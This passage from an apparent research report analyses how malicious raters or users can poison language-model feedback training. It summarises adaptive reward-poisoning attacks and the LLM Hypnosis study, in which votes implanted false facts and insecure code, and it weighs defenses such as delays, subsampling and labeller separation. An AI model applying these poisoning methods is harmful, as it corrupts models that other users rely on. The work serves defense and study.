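### How often developers update their models

Published update schedules range from several times a day to about once a month. *InitGen* (2026) reports the most recent one, for a system that suggests ways to start a conversation with an assistant. Its developers update the model daily from new user interactions.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains a model called Composer on users' responses to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, posted in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they can release a new version as often as every five hours. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit.

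Asghari and colleagues compared update schedules in a research setting at Google DeepMind. Their online methods updated after every 64 comparisons, and their periodic method updated after every 25,600. They used a large reward model in place of human raters.

Meta's schedule for social chatbots was much slower. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta put each finished version in an internal interface where data vendors and others could talk to it and give feedback, so some of the people supplying labels could see successive versions of the model.

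The last column shows the most chances to react that each schedule allows, assuming that raters see every version.

| Developer or experiment | Time or labels between updates | Chances to react |
|---|---|---|
| *InitGen* | One day | 364 in a year |
| Cursor | As little as five hours | About 1,750 in a year |
| Google DeepMind, online | 64 comparisons | 1,562 in 100,000 comparisons |
| Google DeepMind, periodic | 25,600 comparisons | 3 in 100,000 comparisons |
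| Meta | About a month | 14 over 15 versions |

The first two rows concern users rather than paid raters. Users give feedback through ordinary use, such as clicking on a suggestion or keeping an edit, so an attacker would have to influence the model through those actions instead of flipping labels.

### The value of reading the learner's state

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest measurement of what an attacker gains from watching the learner, though in a much simpler system than a language model. It studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but in these experiments it chose at random 10% of the time.

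The attacker sees each action and its honest reward, and may raise or lower the reward by up to a fixed limit. The attacker tries to make the table favour particular actions, and to minimise the number of steps during which the table doesn't yet favour them.

A non-adaptive attacker changes the reward by a fixed rule based on the state, the action and its result. An adaptive attacker also reads the table before choosing the change. The two resemble a malicious rater who reads only each pair of responses and one who also knows the model's current estimates.

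The main example is a row of five states. The agent moves left or right, loses 0.1 per move, and gains 1 for reaching a goal at the right end, so its best policy is always to go right. The attacker wants it to go left in the leftmost state and right everywhere else.

The difficulty is getting the agent to the leftmost state. Once it has learned to go right elsewhere, it moves right 95% of the time and gets to the far left only through a run of random moves. Each extra state then multiplies the expected wait by about 19. An attacker who can read the table avoids this wait by working in stages:

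1. Change the rewards so that going left looks better, which leads the agent to the leftmost state.
2. Teach it the unwanted action there, checking the table to see when it has learned.
3. Teach it to go right again in the other states.

The table gives the average cost over 1,000 runs.

| Attack on the five-state chain | Largest change to a reward | Steps before success |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, designed by hand | 0.2 | 9,430 |
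| Adaptive, designed by hand | 1 | 30.4 |
| Best adaptive attack found | 1 | 13 |

The hand-designed adaptive attack was about 310 times faster, but it could also make changes five times as large, so Zhang and colleagues compared the best attacks they could find under equal limits on the size of changes. At a limit of 1, non-adaptive attacks remained slow. At 0.1, the smallest limit they tried, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

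They then used chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with a limit of 2 for every attacker. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew in proportion to that number.

The theorems are weaker evidence for this difference. The exponential result for the non-adaptive attack is an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a faster attack of the same kind. For the adaptive attack, Zhang and colleagues prove a polynomial bound in grid-like environments, but the permitted changes must be large and the attacker can target only a few states. The bound contains the factor (A/ε)^k, where k is the number of target states, A is the number of actions and ε is the probability of acting at random. With two actions and ε at 10%, each extra target multiplies this factor by 20. The bound stays polynomial only if k grows no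 faster than the logarithm of the total number of states.

An attacker that could read the table still needed a good plan. Zhang and colleagues gave a standard deep-learning algorithm the same access and trained it to attack, but in four experiments it never produced all the target actions unless it started from the hand-designed attack.

Raters have far less access than these attackers, who see every estimate and can alter every reward. A rater can't give one flipped label the weight of ten, and the ring labels only one comparison in a hundred. The adaptive attack also depends on leading the agent to a state it would rarely visit otherwise. Raters can do little like this when the developer chooses the prompts, but chatbot users write their own.

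### A user with only prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested what one user could do by writing prompts and voting the answers up or down. The attacker couldn't edit an answer, see the weights or change anyone else's votes. The researchers mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on the combined data.

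They then asked the model questions with one true and one false option, and counted how often it gave the false option the higher probability. None of these questions were the attacker's prompts, so the test measured what other users might encounter.

| False or unsafe content | Attacker's votes | Ordinary ratings | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about something fictional | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51–65% |
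| Fake financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Fake financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

For the financial news, the attack already had a strong effect with 250 votes. Five times as much ordinary feedback reduced its success rate only from 85% to 73%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%.

In 2026, an extended version of *LLM Hypnosis* reported that the attack also works with DPO. On their poster for that version, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues give success rates on multiple-choice questions of 65% for the fictional facts and 86.7% for the financial news. When the model wrote its own answers, the rates fell to 11% and 8%. An effect in 8% of answers could still matter for a widely used chatbot, but most users who asked about the topic wouldn't see the false claim.

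The experiments were also limited to one small model and a few targets, and a commercial developer may filter out suspicious conversations. The ordinary feedback came from a dataset that Zephyr had already been trained on, so it probably did little to correct the false claims. Real users who voted on answers about the same topic might do more to correct them.

The attacker also supplied a large share of the feedback. Even in the financial news test with the largest number of ordinary ratings, the attacker cast 9% of the votes, nine times the share of labels that the ring or the vendor can flip. Hilel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, but their published tests used at most 10,000 ordinary ratings, far fewer than a large chatbot could collect.

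This user is adaptive without access to the model's internals. In the bandit models, the learner chooses the comparison and the adversary responds to it. Here the user chooses the prompt, which influences the answers the model is likely to write, and votes after seeing them. If the model gives an unhelpful answer, the user can try a different prompt.

A user who controls the prompt can concentrate on a rare topic. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the 100,000 comparisons in the running example, it appears 100 times and the ring labels about one of them. A user with 1,000 votes who chooses the prompts could cast all of them on that topic. Most of the bounds in the earlier sections don't cover an adversary who chooses the prompt, though the one in *Taming the Monster Every Context* does.

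Hilel and colleagues updated the model only once in each test, so they measured the effect of choosing prompts and reading answers but not of reacting to a new version. With repeated updates, the user could ask the public model about the topic, see whether the votes had worked, and cast more only if they hadn't.

### Limiting raters' chances to react

The simplest way to limit how much raters can adapt between rounds is to update the model less often, but training can be less effective when the comparisons come from an older version. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a model trained on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. Their method both updated after every batch and chose uncertain pairs, so the gain can't be attributed to frequent updates alone. Their periodic method, which made about eight updates over 200,000 comparisons, also did much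 better than a single update. A developer may therefore get part of the benefit while giving raters only seven chances to react to a new version.

Needing fewer labels can be a risk. An adversary who can flip 1,000 labels corrupts 0.5% of 200,000 comparisons but 5% of 20,000. Asghari and colleagues used only honest simulated labels, so they didn't test whether the efficient method remains efficient under attack. A developer could use part of the saving to collect extra comparisons or a second label for some of them.

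Infrequent updates also make it easier to undo an attack. The periodic method trains a new reward model and policy from their original starting points each time, so the developer can leave a malicious rater's labels out of the next version. The online method keeps adjusting the same models, whose weights already reflect those labels. Retraining from the start takes more computing power, and it doesn't restore the pairs that honest raters would have seen if the earlier model had behaved differently.

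Meta's results suggest that old data can make training less effective. Nie and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one with prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other with prompts from earlier versions. The chatbot trained on the newer prompts got 10.6% more engagement from active users. Meta's reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 73% of the labels in the September batch but only 57% in October's, where guessing would give 50%. After training on the October data as well, the next model predicted 72% of that batch. The conversations and the product also changed, so the drop isn't only the result of using answers from an older model.

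Better algorithms may reduce the harm from delay. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a small model on answers that were up to 127 updates old. GRPO, a common method, reached 39.0% accuracy, while the new algorithm reached 46.4%, almost the same as with much shorter delays. This experiment used automatic checks instead of human labels. It shows that a policy can learn well from old answers when the reward stays accurate, but Meta's reward models didn't stay accurate.

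A delay also reduces the number of times an adversary can try something, see the result and adjust. If raters judge a version that is d updates behind, they can do this at most (R − 1)/(d + 1) times, rounded down. With 12 monthly updates, a delay of one update reduces the maximum from 11 to 5, and a delay of two reduces it to 3. The delay works only if the raters can't see the newer version elsewhere. For example, a contractor who rates answers from an older version of ChatGPT may still be able to use the current one.

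When feedback comes from users, the developer can train on a random sample of their votes. If it uses 10%, an attacker who casts 1,000 votes gets about 100 into the training data. That helps if the number of malicious votes matters, as Hilel and colleagues found, but their share of the training data stays about the same. The subsampling theorem doesn't establish whether this defense works here, because it covers a fixed dataset. Discarding 90% of the data matters little for a chatbot with millions of votes but is expensive for a developer who has paid for each comparison.

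Meta already selects from its user conversations because there are too many to use. It removes very similar prompts and limits each chatbot character to 3% of the conversations. Nie and colleagues present these rules as ways to keep the data varied, but they could also reduce the effect of someone who repeats the same prompt. A limit on votes per account would be more direct. With a limit of 10, an attacker would need 100 accounts to cast 1,000 votes. But a developer that tailors a model to one company, as Cursor is considering, has fewer users to select from, so each has more influence.

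Separating the people who write prompts from those who label the answers removes the main power of the user in *LLM Hypnosis*. Suppose the ring writes 1,000 prompts on its chosen topic. Its members control all 1,000 labels if they also label the answers, but only about 10 if the developer assigns the labelling at random. For prompts written by the vendor, the developer can send the answers to the other three suppliers.

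Meta uses both static and interactive annotation. In static annotation, raters judge answers in conversations that someone else has already had. In interactive annotation, they talk to the chatbot themselves and rate its answers after each turn. This lets a rater test a weakness and follow it up, which Meta used to find characters that broke their instructions. To keep that benefit, a developer could let one person hold the conversation and pay another to label it, but the labeller would have to read the whole conversation.

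Separation is harder when the feedback comes from users, because they know best whether an answer helped them. Cursor's method depends on users' reactions to its work on their own code. After finding that models trained to predict users' reactions had biases, such as favouring flattery at the end of a conversation, Meta used the models' predictions to help select training examples but kept them out of the reward for reinforcement learning. A malicious user could still influence which examples Meta selected, but the main reward came from a model trained on paid raters' preferences.
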